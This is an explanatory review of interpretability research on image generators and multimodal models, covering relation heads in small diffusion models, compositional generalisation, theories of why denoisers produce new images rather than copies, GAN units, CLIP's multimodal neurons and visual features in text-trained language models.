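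Removing the object head's contribution from the shape words reduced shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. No other head had a comparable effect, but the model must have other ways to get the shapes right, since it still did so about three-quarters of the time.

Last, the researchers tested whether the two heads are connected by giving the object head artificial image tokens made only of position codes and the relation head's output. Tokens in the tagged area attended to "square". Without the relation head's output, no clear pattern appeared. The object head can therefore use the tag without the network's other intermediate computations.

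Relation heads also formed in the two middle-sized models. The smallest model had none and placed objects correctly in less than 10% of images.

### With T5, the last noun contains the arrangement

The same search found no clear relation head in the T5 model, so Wang and colleagues blocked attention to one word at a time. Blocking the relation words hardly changed the pictures. Blocking the first shape word reduced arrangement accuracy by 15%, and blocking the second reduced shape, binding and arrangement accuracy by 50%. Blocking the end-of-sentence marker severely reduced accuracy on every measure.

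This is probably because T5 has already copied the relation into the nouns. In the example, its vector for "circle" would contain both the shape and the fact that something else is below and to the right. But the blocking test cannot prove this, because a model without access to "circle" also has trouble drawing one, and the arrangement score requires both objects.

To get better evidence, the researchers split the vector of the second shape word into parts:

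vector = shape of object 2 + colour of object 2 + shape of object 1 + relation

The researchers estimated each part by comparing the vectors across many prompts. The relation accounted for 12% of the variation in T5's vectors and 21% after the generator first transformed them, which made it the largest part. The generator therefore seems to amplify the information it needs. When the researchers repeated the search through the weights using these relation parts instead of the relation words, they found a head that turns them into a gradient over the canvas. The T5 model therefore also places objects with a gradient, but it reads the relation from a noun.

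They then edited the vector for "square" in the prompt "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", subtracting the "lower left" part and adding three times the "lower right" part. The objects moved to the new arrangement and kept their shapes and colours, although the prompt was unchanged. This is strong evidence that the generator uses the relation stored in the noun's vector. Because the added part was three times its natural size, the result does not show how much that one word contributes in normal use.

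### The effect of adding "the"

The two circuits respond very differently to small changes in wording. In the training captions, the second object never had an article. The figures below are arrangement accuracy for the largest models, in per cent:

| Text encoder | "square is left of circle" (as in training) | "square is left of the circle" | "square left of circle" | "square left of the circle" |
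|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors with position | 84.3 | 86.2 | 82.3 | 84.2 |
| T5 | 80.8 | 49.8 | 60.8 | 40.0 |
| CLIP | 75.9 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 76.8 |

With "the" added, the T5 model still drew the right objects and matched colours to shapes more often than before (89% against 82%). Only the arrangement was wrong, and the error was in a consistent direction. Over all eight relations, the horizontal offset between the objects should average about zero, but the first-named object was on average 34 pixels to the left of the other.

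The circuit explains the error. Wang and colleagues found that adding "the" shifts T5's vector for the second noun partly along the directions that represent relations, so the generator responds as if the prompt had described a different arrangement. They compared the relation head's gradient with the ideal one on a scale from −1 (opposite direction) to 1 (same direction). The average was −0.98 before "the" was added. A gradient that is almost exactly reversed can still guide placement, because later layers can learn to use it in reverse. Adding "the" changed the average to 0.45, a much looser match. Colour synonyms and inverted sentences also severely reduced the T5 model's arrangement accuracy.

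In the random-vector model, adding "the" only shifts the next noun by one position and leaves the rest of its vector unchanged. Putting an article before both nouns still lowered the model's accuracy from 76% to 61% under stricter scoring, which requires exactly the requested relation. The T5 model's accuracy fell from 75% to 31% on the same prompts.

Wang and colleagues attribute the fragility to reading the object and the relation from a single word, but their results with CLIP, a pretrained encoder that learned to match captions with pictures, show that this explanation is incomplete. The generator trained with CLIP also reads the arrangement mainly from the second shape word, and removing two of its heads makes the arrangement nearly random, yet adding "the" does not harm its performance. The fragility may depend on how far, and in which direction, the encoder's vector for the noun moves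 when the wording changes. Training on more varied captions might also teach a T5 model to ignore such shifts.

### Earlier experiments on combining properties

Before researchers traced circuits in these small generators, they studied how the models learn to combine the properties of a single object. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used drawings that varied in shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). The model received three numbers instead of a caption. It trained on large red circles and the three kinds of object that differ from them in only one property, then had to draw the four remaining combinations.

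The model learned the objects in order of their distance from the training data. It generated objects one property away from a training example correctly after about 20 passes through the data. The small blue triangle, which is two properties away from every training example, took about 40 passes and then improved suddenly.

Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness by multiplication. A drawing counts as correct only if its shape, colour and size are all correct. If each is right half the time, independently of the others, all three are right 12.5% of the time, and if each is right 90% of the time, the figure is 73%. They also give a simple model of learning. If a network has probability p of acquiring each of n skills at every step, the probability that it has all of them after t steps is:

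P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p = 0.05, a single skill has a 64% chance of being in place after 20 steps, but three skills together have only a 26% chance. The combined score rises late and steeply even though the skills can develop independently, unlike in the induction-head calculation, where weak parts slowed one another's learning. In the actual experiment, colour held back the rest.

The model also needed training data in which the properties varied separately. When the only small objects in training were triangles, it drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training on some of the missing combinations did not correct this.

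Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found that a model learns a property faster when that property changes the pixels more. They call the size of this change the property's concept signal. For example, a model learns colour faster if the red and blue differ more, and size faster if the large and small circles differ more. This fits how diffusion models are trained, since getting a property wrong adds more to the training error when the property changes the picture more.

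The researchers trained models on images of large red, large blue and small red circles, then tested them on drawing small blue ones. When size had the stronger signal, a model first drew small red circles and only later corrected the colour. The models became able to draw small blue circles before normal prompts could produce them. When the researchers strengthened the colour in the input, or shifted the internal vectors towards "blue", all five runs produced the right picture from about training step 6,000. With normal input, some runs needed about 8,000 steps and others never succeeded.

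Park and colleagues traced the delay to the part of the network that processes the input. When they put that part from a fully trained model into copies saved earlier in training, the copies could draw small blue circles from about the point in training when the stronger prompts began to work. A low score on normal prompts may therefore mean only that the model has not yet learned to connect the words to something it can already draw.

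When trained on incomplete captions, the model learned redness as part of being a triangle. As the researchers removed the word "red" from more of the captions for red triangles, requests for blue triangles produced purple ones and finally red ones.

Progress on new combinations may not be steady either. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) shows mathematically that, in a simplified two-layer network, the error on unseen combinations can fall, rise and fall again early in training. It also reports the predicted pattern in text-conditioned diffusion models.

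### Which combinations the training data must include

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, kept the number of training images fixed and varied how many combinations of colour and shape those images covered. Covering more combinations improved accuracy on combinations missing from training, even though each covered combination had fewer examples. Adding examples of the same combinations gave no consistent benefit. With about 15,000 images, accuracy on missing combinations was around 40% when each shape appeared in two colours on average, and 100% when it appeared in six or more.

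Jeong and colleagues trained generators with about 90 million parameters on rendered scenes of spheres and cubes, and withheld an increasing number of combinations from training. Performance on the withheld combinations collapsed as their number grew. The models recombined colours and objects most easily, had more trouble with colours and counts, and did worst with colours and spatial relations. Wang and colleagues found their circuits using an easier test, in which the prompts had the same combinations of shapes, colours and relations as the training data. Withholding some pairs of shape and relation would show whether a separate relation head helps a model with arrangements absent from its training data.

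In experiments on simple shapes, *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) found that models trained to produce continuous values combined properties more consistently than models trained to predict discrete image tokens. A diffusion transformer learned to generate every unseen combination when it received exact values for the properties, but failed on some when it received only rough categories or when training randomly omitted labels.

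Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, tested whether models can draw more objects than any training picture contained, and found that only some could. In the successful models, the prediction for each part of the image depended mainly on nearby pixels and on the part of the input relevant to that location, so these models can handle each extra object locally. When Bradley forced a failing model to work this way, it succeeded too.

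Values outside the training range remain difficult. The models of Sethi and colleagues trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels and could draw radii up to 24, but failed at 27 and above. In a model that controlled four properties, requesting a position outside the training range reduced shape accuracy from 100% to 32% and size accuracy to 80%, while colour accuracy stayed at 100%. Requesting an unfamiliar size did not affect position. This asymmetry would be expected if the network determined an object's location before drawing its shape there, as the random-vector circuit does, but Sethi and colleagues did not look for such a circuit.

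### From small generators to large ones

For the strongest result from the two-object task, Wang and colleagues trained the same generator design on the same pictures with different text encoders. The circuits differed, and the difference must therefore result from the encoder. This comparison is impractical with commercial generators. Two finished commercial models would also differ in their data, size and training, any of which could explain a difference between their circuits.

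Controlled training does not guarantee a full explanation. The two-stage circuit explains placement well and shape partly, but it does not explain how the square becomes red. Findings can also change with design choices that seem minor. When Sethi and colleagues tested rotation angles outside the training range, their transformer averaged 68% accuracy, while a U-Net of similar size averaged 11%. The transformer's results also varied widely across ten training runs that differed only in random seed. Four runs handled every angle well, and three failed badly near the angle farthest from the training data.

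Wang and colleagues applied their methods to one pretrained generator, PixArt-Sigma, which arranged objects poorly and reached meaningful accuracy for only 8 of 30 object pairs. They blocked one word at a time in its best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", and found that the position information was mostly in the relation words, with some in the nouns. Their small T5 model hardly used the relation words. Their search through the weights found three candidate relation heads in PixArt-Sigma, but a match in the weights does not prove that the model relies on those heads.

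Generators with joint attention, such as FLUX.1 (where other researchers have traced candidate pathways for binding), are harder to predict because their text vectors keep changing inside the generator. Even if the encoder kept the relation out of the nouns' vectors, the generator could copy it into them, so knowing the encoder would not be enough to predict which word the image tokens get the relation from.

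## Mathematical accounts of how a denoiser makes new images

Small generators can often draw combinations of colour and shape that were missing from their training data. But a denoiser that minimised its error perfectly on a finite set of images could only reproduce those images, so anything new must come from how real networks fall short of that perfect denoiser. Several researchers have tried to work out mathematically how they fall short and which images result.

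### The ideal denoiser copies its training set

Let x₁ to x_N be the training images, and let x be one of them with noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel. The network has to recover the clean image, which is equivalent to predicting the noise. The average that minimises its squared error weights each training image by how likely that image is to have produced x:

D(x) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, where wᵢ = softmax(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

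The term ‖x − xᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared pixel differences between the noisy image and training image i, and the softmax runs over all N training images.

This is very close to an attention look-up, with the noisy image as the query and the training images as both keys and values. Expanding the squared distance gives the dot product x · xᵢ divided by σ², plus a correction for the length of xᵢ and a term that cancels because it is the same for every image. The noise level σ² takes the place of √d in attention, so matching becomes stricter as the noise falls.

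Suppose each image is a single pixel and the training set contains only −1 and +1. The formula then simplifies to D(x) = tanh(x/σ²). For an input of 0.5, the output is about 0.46 at σ = 1, because +1 gets 73% of the weight and −1 gets 27%. At σ = 0.5, the same input gives about 0.96, with 98% of the weight on +1. As σ approaches zero, the output approaches +1 for every positive input and −1 for every negative one.

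Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe the feedback that makes the exact solution to a diffusion model's training objective reproduce only training images. The closer a sample is to one training image, the more weight that image gets and the more strongly the next step pulls the sample towards it, until that image has all the weight. According to *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026), the objective for flow models also has an exact solution that reproduces only training samples.

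### Small neighbourhoods allow new combinations

The ideal denoiser compares whole images. A network that uses only part of the image to denoise each pixel cannot do this, and that limit is enough to make it produce new images.

Suppose the training set has two images of two pixels each, (−1, −1) and (+1, +1), and the noisy input is (0.5, −0.3) at σ = 0.5. The ideal denoiser adds up the evidence from both pixels and outputs tanh(0.2/0.25), or about 0.66, for each, so the sample moves towards (+1, +1). If each output pixel can depend only on the same pixel of the input, the best denoiser applies tanh(x/σ²) to each pixel separately, which gives 0.96 and −0.83. The sample then moves towards (+1, −1), which is not in the training set. This second denoiser can produce four images instead of two, and with 100 pixels it could produce 2¹⁰⁰.

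Kamb and Ganguli applied this idea to convolutional networks. They assumed locality, meaning that each output pixel depends only on a square neighbourhood in the input, and equivariance, meaning that the network treats every location alike, because a convolution applies the same filters everywhere. They then derived the best possible denoiser under these constraints. It has the same form as the ideal denoiser, but each pixel has its own set of weights, which come from comparing its neighbourhood with patches of the training images.

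With equivariance alone, the denoiser can produce only shifted copies of training images. With locality alone, it can combine patches from different images, but each patch has to stay where it was in the original. With both, any patch can appear anywhere, and the result is a mosaic in which neighbouring patches have to fit together. For example, if the training set consists of one all-black and one all-white image and the neighbourhoods are 3 × 3 pixels, every pixel in a finished image is black or white and matches the majority of its neighbourhood. A broad white stripe on black meets that condition, but a single white pixel on black does not, because most of its neighbourhood is black.

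The theory does not predict the size of the neighbourhoods. Kamb and Ganguli measured it in trained networks and found that it shrank during generation, from much of the image at high noise to less than about five pixels near the end. Once they had set the sizes, they could compute images from the theory's formula without training a network. They gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting images using r², which is 1 for a perfect match. On four sets of small images (handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and faces), the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the dataset and the type of network.

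The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on images of clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs, and the formula produced the same extra legs from the same noise. When neighbourhoods are only a few pixels wide, one part of the picture can turn into a leg without any information about how many legs there already are.

Faces were a partial exception, as the U-Net's faces matched the version without equivariance better. Eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same place in every training picture, and this U-Net's layers can use information from the whole image, including the borders, so it can determine each pixel's position.

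Self-attention weakens the fit, as expected, because it lets distant positions exchange information directly. For a U-Net with self-attention layers trained on the everyday objects, the median r² fell to about 0.77, still well above the ideal denoiser's 0.48. In many cases the network seemed to have turned the predicted mosaic into a recognisable object on a smoother background. Kamb and Ganguli have no theory of how attention does this.

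### Whether locality comes from the network or the data

The U-Net on faces suggests a weakness in the first assumption. A network's design does not force it to be local if its layers can use information from the whole image. Diffusion transformers are a clearer case, because every patch can attend to every other patch from the first layer.

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that networks become local because nearby pixels in natural images tend to have similar values. They start from the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that is a linear function of its input. The filter splits the image into principal components, which are patterns of pixels that vary together across the dataset, and multiplies each component by λ²/(λ² + σ²), where λ² is the component's variance and σ² is the noise variance. Patterns stronger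 than the noise pass through almost unchanged, and weaker ones mostly disappear.

A two-pixel example shows how this produces locality. Each pixel has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The components are the pixels' sum, with variance 1.9, and their difference, with variance 0.1. At σ² = 1, the filter keeps 66% of the sum and 9% of the difference, so the first output pixel is 0.37 times its own input plus 0.28 times its neighbour's. At σ² = 0.01, it is 0.95 times its own input plus 0.04 times its neighbour's. The filter uses the neighbour when the noise is strong and barely uses it when the noise is weak, which is the shrinking that Kamb and Ganguli measured. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbour's weight would be zero at every noise level.

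Lukoianov and colleagues tested this on real networks by measuring how much one output pixel changes when each input pixel changes. A U-Net and a diffusion transformer trained on the same images had similar sensitivity patterns, and both resembled the Wiener filter's. In a network trained on centred faces, the pattern for a pixel near one eye followed correlations across the face, including with the other eye, rather than forming a compact square.

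They also added a faint letter W to every training image. Each W was a single random colour, so all its pixels varied together. A U-Net trained from scratch on these images developed a W-shaped sensitivity pattern, even at low noise levels, where the pattern would normally be a small spot. This is strong evidence that the data can determine which pixels a convolutional network uses.

Finally, they replaced Kamb and Ganguli's measured squares with regions computed from the pixel correlations. The table gives the average r² between each method's pictures and those of a trained U-Net without self-attention. A negative value means the method did worse than predicting the same average value everywhere.

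| Method | Everyday objects | Faces | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Square patches from any location | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Patches shaped by a trained network's sensitivity | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Regions computed from pixel correlations | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| A second U-Net with different starting weights | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

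The fourth method comes from *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, a separate patch-based account. Kamb and Ganguli's square patches score far lower here than in their own tests, which used different trained networks and reported medians instead of averages, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. The ranking within the table is still informative. Even the best formula scores far below the second U-Net on digits, so pixel correlations leave much of the network's behaviour unexplained.

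The argument also depends on the network more than the title suggests. The ideal denoiser has access to the same data and is not local at all, so pixel correlations produce locality only in a denoiser that is already limited in some way, here by being linear. In their revised abstract, Lukoianov and colleagues say that architecture influences image quality but mainly serves to capture locality already in the data.

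Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, show that the images a diffusion model generates depend heavily on its denoiser's architecture. They trained several U-Nets on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and started each from the same noise. The standard network, which shrinks the image three times before expanding it again, produced fairly realistic new faces. A network with four shrinking stages, in which each output pixel can depend on a larger area of the input, mostly reproduced training photographs. A network with two stages produced badly distorted faces. Reducing the number of channels blurred the images, although each pixel could depend on the same area as in the standard network.

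The data never changed, so data statistics alone cannot explain why one network copied and another did not. Neighbourhood size cannot explain the blurred faces either. These results are compatible with the W experiment, which was about the pixels a network uses, not whether it copies. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model works well only when the restrictions built into its network happen to suit the images it has to learn.

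### New images come before copies in training

Many networks are large enough to memorise their training set but don't, and the reason seems to be how long they train. A model memorises when it reproduces training images and generalises when it makes good new ones. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether a generated sample reveals which training set the model learned from.

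Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained U-Nets with 4 million parameters on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale faces. They counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of faces. Copies began to appear after roughly 300 steps per training image (about 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces and 3 million for 10,000), so the period in which the network makes good new images grows with the dataset. Wider networks reached their best quality sooner and also began copying sooner.

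Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set in every step, so that after a given number of steps every network had trained on each of its images equally often. Larger datasets still delayed copying in proportion to their size, so less frequent training on each image does not explain the delay.

They attribute the delay to the shape of the function the network has to learn. In the one-pixel example, the ideal output jumps from −1 to +1 around zero, and its slope there is 1/σ², which is 4 at σ = 0.5 and 100 at σ = 0.1. With many training values along the line, the ideal output at low noise is a staircase with a step for each value. A smooth curve through the staircase would leave a new value almost unchanged instead of moving it to the nearest training value. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first and sharp detail much later, so for a long period they have learned the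 curve but not the steps. Above a certain dataset size, which depends on the network, they lack the capacity to represent the steps and never memorise, however long they train.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, found the same proportional delay with 2,048 to 16,384 colour images of everyday objects. Larger networks began copying sooner but also made better pictures before that point, so a simple ratio of network size to dataset size cannot account for both effects. Unexpectedly, the distance between the generated and real images fell, rose and fell again during training, whether they measured it against the training images or against unseen ones. They could not explain this pattern, and it did not appear in similar experiments on the larger ImageNet dataset.

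The same experiments showed that a good score on the usual measures of image quality does not mean a model has generalised. These measures compare a collection of generated images with a collection of real ones, and the scores hardly differed between training and test images, even once the model was making copies.

Marion and Wu think researchers have largely resolved why large models don't memorise, and want them to study what models learn before memorisation begins. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, by contrast, considers it unresolved whether diffusion models truly generalise at all. The proportional delay is well supported for datasets of up to tens of thousands of images, but applying it to commercial training sets is an extrapolation. Bonnaire and colleagues also cite earlier work in which two large models, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, reproduced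 some of their training images.

### Prompts, meaning and large transformers

None of these formulas has a term for a text prompt, and how to add one is not obvious. If the ideal denoiser averaged only the training images with exactly the requested caption, it could produce only one picture for most captions and none for a new caption. A useful theory must explain how a network relates a new caption to the ones it has seen. The local use of the input that Bradley found in models able to draw extra objects may be part of the explanation. Marion and Wu suggest testing models on unseen prompts to distinguish new images from copies.

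The formulas also compare pixels rather than objects. They can explain why generated trousers have three legs, but nothing in the formulas corresponds to a leg. Pixel correlations describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and Lukoianov and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks can learn more complicated patterns.

Transformers pose a further difficulty because their useful context changes from image to image, whereas the formulas use fixed regions at each noise level. Kang, Chen and Cheng (2026), in *How Do DiTs Denoise?*, tested this by letting a trained transformer see only selected patches and measuring how much its error rose. At low noise, error rose least when the patches were chosen by the attention weights for that image, rather than by distance, average sensitivity or pixel correlations. At high noise, choosing the nearest patches worked as well or better, particularly on ImageNet.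 Patches chosen by the attention of a model with 131 million parameters also helped one with 459 million, so the useful context seems to depend more on the images than on the network.

A trained network also has no access to its training images while it generates, so it cannot directly compute the weighted averages in the formulas. Kang and colleagues propose that attention gathers the relevant context and the MLPs use patterns stored in their weights to predict the clean patch from it. To support this, they replaced the separate MLPs in each layer with a single shared store of patterns and got images of similar quality. This shows that layers can share the stored patterns, but not what any of the patterns represents.

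## Single neurons and features that respond to a concept in words and pictures

To find out what a trained network's stored patterns represent, researchers can try to identify the object or property that a single unit corresponds to. This method is older than today's diffusion models, and researchers first applied it to a different kind of image generator.

### Units that draw trees and doors

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN turns a list of random numbers into a picture in one pass. It trains against a second network, which learns to tell generated pictures from real ones.

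The researchers used generators trained on churches, living rooms, kitchens and other scenes. In the layers they examined most closely, each of 512 units produces a small map of where in the picture it is active. They enlarged each map, kept only the most active area, and compared it with the area that a separate segmentation network labelled as, say, "table". The score is called intersection over union:

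IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one region

Two 100-pixel regions that share 50 pixels cover 150 in total, so their overlap score is 50/150, or 0.33. One unit in the dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables differed in colour, material and shape. In the same layer, 31 units matched tables or parts of tables. Units that matched objects were most common in the middle layers, while units in late layers matched materials, edges and colours. In a bedroom generator, the number of object units grew during training.

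A unit that draws the shadow under the table would be active in almost the same place as a unit that draws the table, so a good match does not prove that a unit draws the table. Bau and colleagues therefore turned units off by setting them to zero, or on by setting them to their typical value for that object. They then measured how much of the object the segmentation network found. Most objects depend on several units, so they searched for the set of 20 units with the largest effect.

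Switching off 20 units removed most of the people from generated conference rooms, and switching off other sets did the same for curtains and windows. Switching off the units for tables and chairs made them smaller or sparser but rarely removed them. Windows were just as hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned to treat chairs as essential to a conference room and windows as essential to a bedroom. But more than 20 units may be able to draw a chair, and the remaining ones may make up for the loss, as the weaker induction heads did in Singh and colleagues' experiments.

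When Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door units at one point on a church wall, a door appeared whose size, orientation and style suited the building. The same change in the sky or on a tree produced no door. The change also had a larger effect on later layers when it was made near buildings than near trees or sky. Later layers therefore determine details of the door that the 20 units don't contain, based on the surroundings, and can also suppress the door, though the researchers could not explain how.

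The researchers also found 20 units that were active where pictures had visible flaws. Switching them off reduced a standard measure of the difference between generated and real pictures from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it almost unchanged at 43.17. The test used pictures that strongly activated the 20 flaw-related units, so the improvement in typical pictures is probably smaller.

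### One neuron for a photograph, a drawing and a name

CLIP consists of one network for pictures and another for captions, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found neurons in the picture network that respond to the same subject in several forms. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man's costume, comic-book drawings of him, and pictures of the written word "spider". Another responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

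The researchers could interpret 76% of a sample of 50 neurons from one late layer. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and the researchers could not explain the remaining 6%. Some of the unrelated things had similarly spelled names. For example, one neuron responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

Goh and colleagues consider such neurons a natural result of training with captions. Language networks tend to learn features for topics, and the picture network needs corresponding features for its vectors to match those of the language network.

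The same neurons lead CLIP to misclassify pictures that contain writing. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its vector with those of the candidate descriptions, and each score is roughly a weighted sum of neuron activations, regardless of what caused them. A neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to "$$$", so writing those symbols on a photograph of a dog raises the score for "piggy bank".

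*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a test of this effect on 1,000 photographs, each with the same text printed on it in eight places, which changed about 7% to 8% of the pixels. "Trash" changed the classification to "waste container" in 95.4% of cases, "meow" changed it to "Siamese cat" in 46.5%, and "$$$" changed it to "piggy bank" in 36.4%. A photograph of a chihuahua with "pizza" printed on it was classified as pizza with 83.7% probability and as a chihuahua with 1.5%. Handwritten labels on real objects could also change the classification.

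The researchers chose "trash", "meow" and "$$$" after inspecting neurons, so these successes support their interpretation of them. They found "pizza" by trying category names instead. But printed text alters many neurons at once, so the test cannot show that a particular one caused the error. Goh and colleagues had more direct evidence for some emotion neurons. They gave CLIP a blank picture, raised one neuron's activation, and found that the score for the corresponding emotion word increased.

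### What a neuron's strongest examples leave out

Bau and colleagues tested how well a unit's strongest examples describe it. For each unit in one layer of the living-room generator, they asked people to describe the highlighted areas in the pictures that activated it most. In one unit's top 20 pictures, the highlighted areas were mostly sofas, so people called it a sofa unit, but across 1,000 pictures it was mostly active on ceilings.

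Such clear conflicts were rare. People agreed on a description for 201 of the 512 units, but not for the other 311. The automatic method confidently labelled 154 of the 201, and most raters accepted 149 of those labels. A gallery of well-labelled examples therefore misrepresents the layer as a whole.

Weak responses can also reveal associations. Goh and colleagues sorted about 650 pictures by how strongly they activated a neuron for Donald Trump. Of the pictures that activated it most strongly, more than 90% were related to him. The neuron also responded, less strongly, to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. Weak activations are far more common than extreme ones, and they contribute to the weighted sums that determine CLIP's output.

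A network can represent something without having a neuron for it. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, reports that CLIP often recognised photographs of San Francisco, although the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information lay in a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated pattern. Later researchers have therefore often used sparse autoencoders to search for features instead of labelling neurons one by one.

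A complete list of what activates a unit would not show what the network uses the unit for. Bau and colleagues showed what their tree units do by turning them off while the network generated pictures of churches, which removed trees but left the buildings in place. Their experiments with chairs and doors also revealed limits that examples alone could not have shown. Their evidence still depends on the segmentation network, which sometimes mislabelled the distorted pictures made by less capable GANs.

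### Visual knowledge in text-trained models

CLIP learned from pictures and captions together, so neurons that respond to both are not very surprising. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied a system that joined GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, to an image encoder trained only on pictures. A single linear layer, trained on pictures with captions while GPT-J's weights stayed fixed, converted the encoder's output into vectors that GPT-J could take as input.

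To test whether the linear layer translates pictures into vectors close to the matching words, such as "horse" for a picture of a horse, the researchers found the words nearest to each converted vector and scored how well they matched the picture. These words scored 19.17, about the same as words nearest to random vectors (19.22) and lower than the system's captions (23.62). The translation into words therefore has to take place inside GPT-J.

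They traced it to units in the MLPs. When such a unit is active, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, which makes some next words more likely. One unit in layer 14 was active on horses and promoted words like "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Most of the influential units were in layers 5 to 10 of 28.

For each picture, the researchers ranked units by their estimated influence on the first noun in the caption. Removing up to 6,400 of the highest-ranked units, about 1.4% of the total, reduced the probability of that noun by 80% on average, while removing as many random units from the same layers had little effect. A difference was likely, because the ranking favoured units that affected that noun. A separate test supports the idea that the units respond to particular objects. In 12 categories, the area where they were active matched the object better than the area where random units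 were active.

Since GPT-J's weights never changed, the horse unit must have learned its output from text alone. Training the linear layer on captioned pictures later connected the unit to pictures of horses.

Language models can also process pictures made of text. ASCII art arranges typed characters into a drawing, and SVG code lists shapes with their coordinates and colours. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, examined both in language models made by Anthropic, using features from a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer. They removed any comments that named the parts of a drawing. One feature was active on the eyes of both ASCII and SVG faces, and on descriptions of eyes in several languages. Features for mouths and noses were also active in both kinds of drawing, and others responded to whole animals, such as cats and dogs.

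These features depend on context. The eye feature doesn't activate on an @ sign alone, but it does when the @ follows a few characters that outline the top of a head. In SVG code, it activates on an eye's circle only if an earlier circle has established the face. When the researchers moved the eyes to the start of the code, ahead of the face, the feature stopped responding to them, because a language model processes text in order and the face had not yet appeared.

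The order of the code caused other errors. In one drawing of a dog, made by a person, the nose feature responded only after the researchers moved the nose below the eyes in the code. In another drawing of a dog, the mouth feature responded most strongly to the red collar when they moved the curves of the mouth away from the eyes.

Tarng and colleagues then gave a model the code for a smiling face, asked for a similar drawing, and strengthened or weakened one feature while it wrote. Weakening a "say smile" feature produced a straight mouth, and weakening it further produced a frown. Changing the same feature also turned an ASCII smile into a frown. Strengthening a "say cat" feature added ears, whiskers and a muzzle but kept the original's bold colours and round shapes.

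The features that worked best for this make a word such as "smile" more likely to come next. Features that respond to a smile already in the input were less effective, so recognising a shape and drawing it seem to depend partly on different features. Tarng and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and give examples rather than success rates. They did not investigate how the models get from characters or coordinates to an eye feature, or whether the models could have learned these features from text alone.

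In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied what text alone contributes. They trained language models from scratch on different mixtures of text, connected each to an image encoder, trained the combination on pictures, and tested it with questions about pictures. Increasing the share of code, mathematics and science improved the results until these made up about 75% of the text. Small amounts of text describing the visible world helped, but adding more soon helped little.

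The best mixture in a finer search contained about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. It averaged 32.7% on the picture questions, while the worst scored 30.7%. Every model used the same random seed, so the experiment does not show how much of this 2-point difference is due to chance.

Reasoning text helped about as much with each of three image encoders. Results on recognising objects and reading text in pictures varied more with the encoder and depended more on the later training with pictures. Text seems to contribute more to reasoning about a picture than to perceiving it. But Han and colleagues also found that models can answer some visual questions from language alone, so a higher score does not always mean that a model is using the picture better.

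### Do vision and language models converge?

Han and colleagues see their results as support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, models trained on different kinds of data develop increasingly similar representations as they grow, because text and images reflect the same world.

Researchers usually test whether a vision model and a language model group items similarly, which doesn't require the models to share neurons. They give pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model. For each picture-caption pair, they find the 20 pictures closest to the picture in the vision model and the 20 captions closest to the caption in the language model. They then count how many pairs appear in both groups. If five do, the overlap is 25%. With 1,000 pairs, random choice would give about 2%.

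A score above chance shows that the models group some of the same things together, but not that they have the same representation. For example, both might separate dogs from churches but differ in how they represent a dog's posture. Captions also leave out much of what a picture shows. Han and colleagues averaged the score over three vision models, including a version of CLIP, which had learned from captions. Agreement between CLIP and a language model is therefore weak evidence that vision alone leads to the same representation.

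The system that Schwettmann and colleagues studied avoids this problem, because its image encoder was never trained on language. A linear layer can only rotate, stretch and combine the encoder's numbers, yet GPT-J could use the result to write captions, so the encoder's and GPT-J's representations must share some structure. However, the linear layer had to be trained on captioned pictures, and the translation into words took place inside GPT-J.

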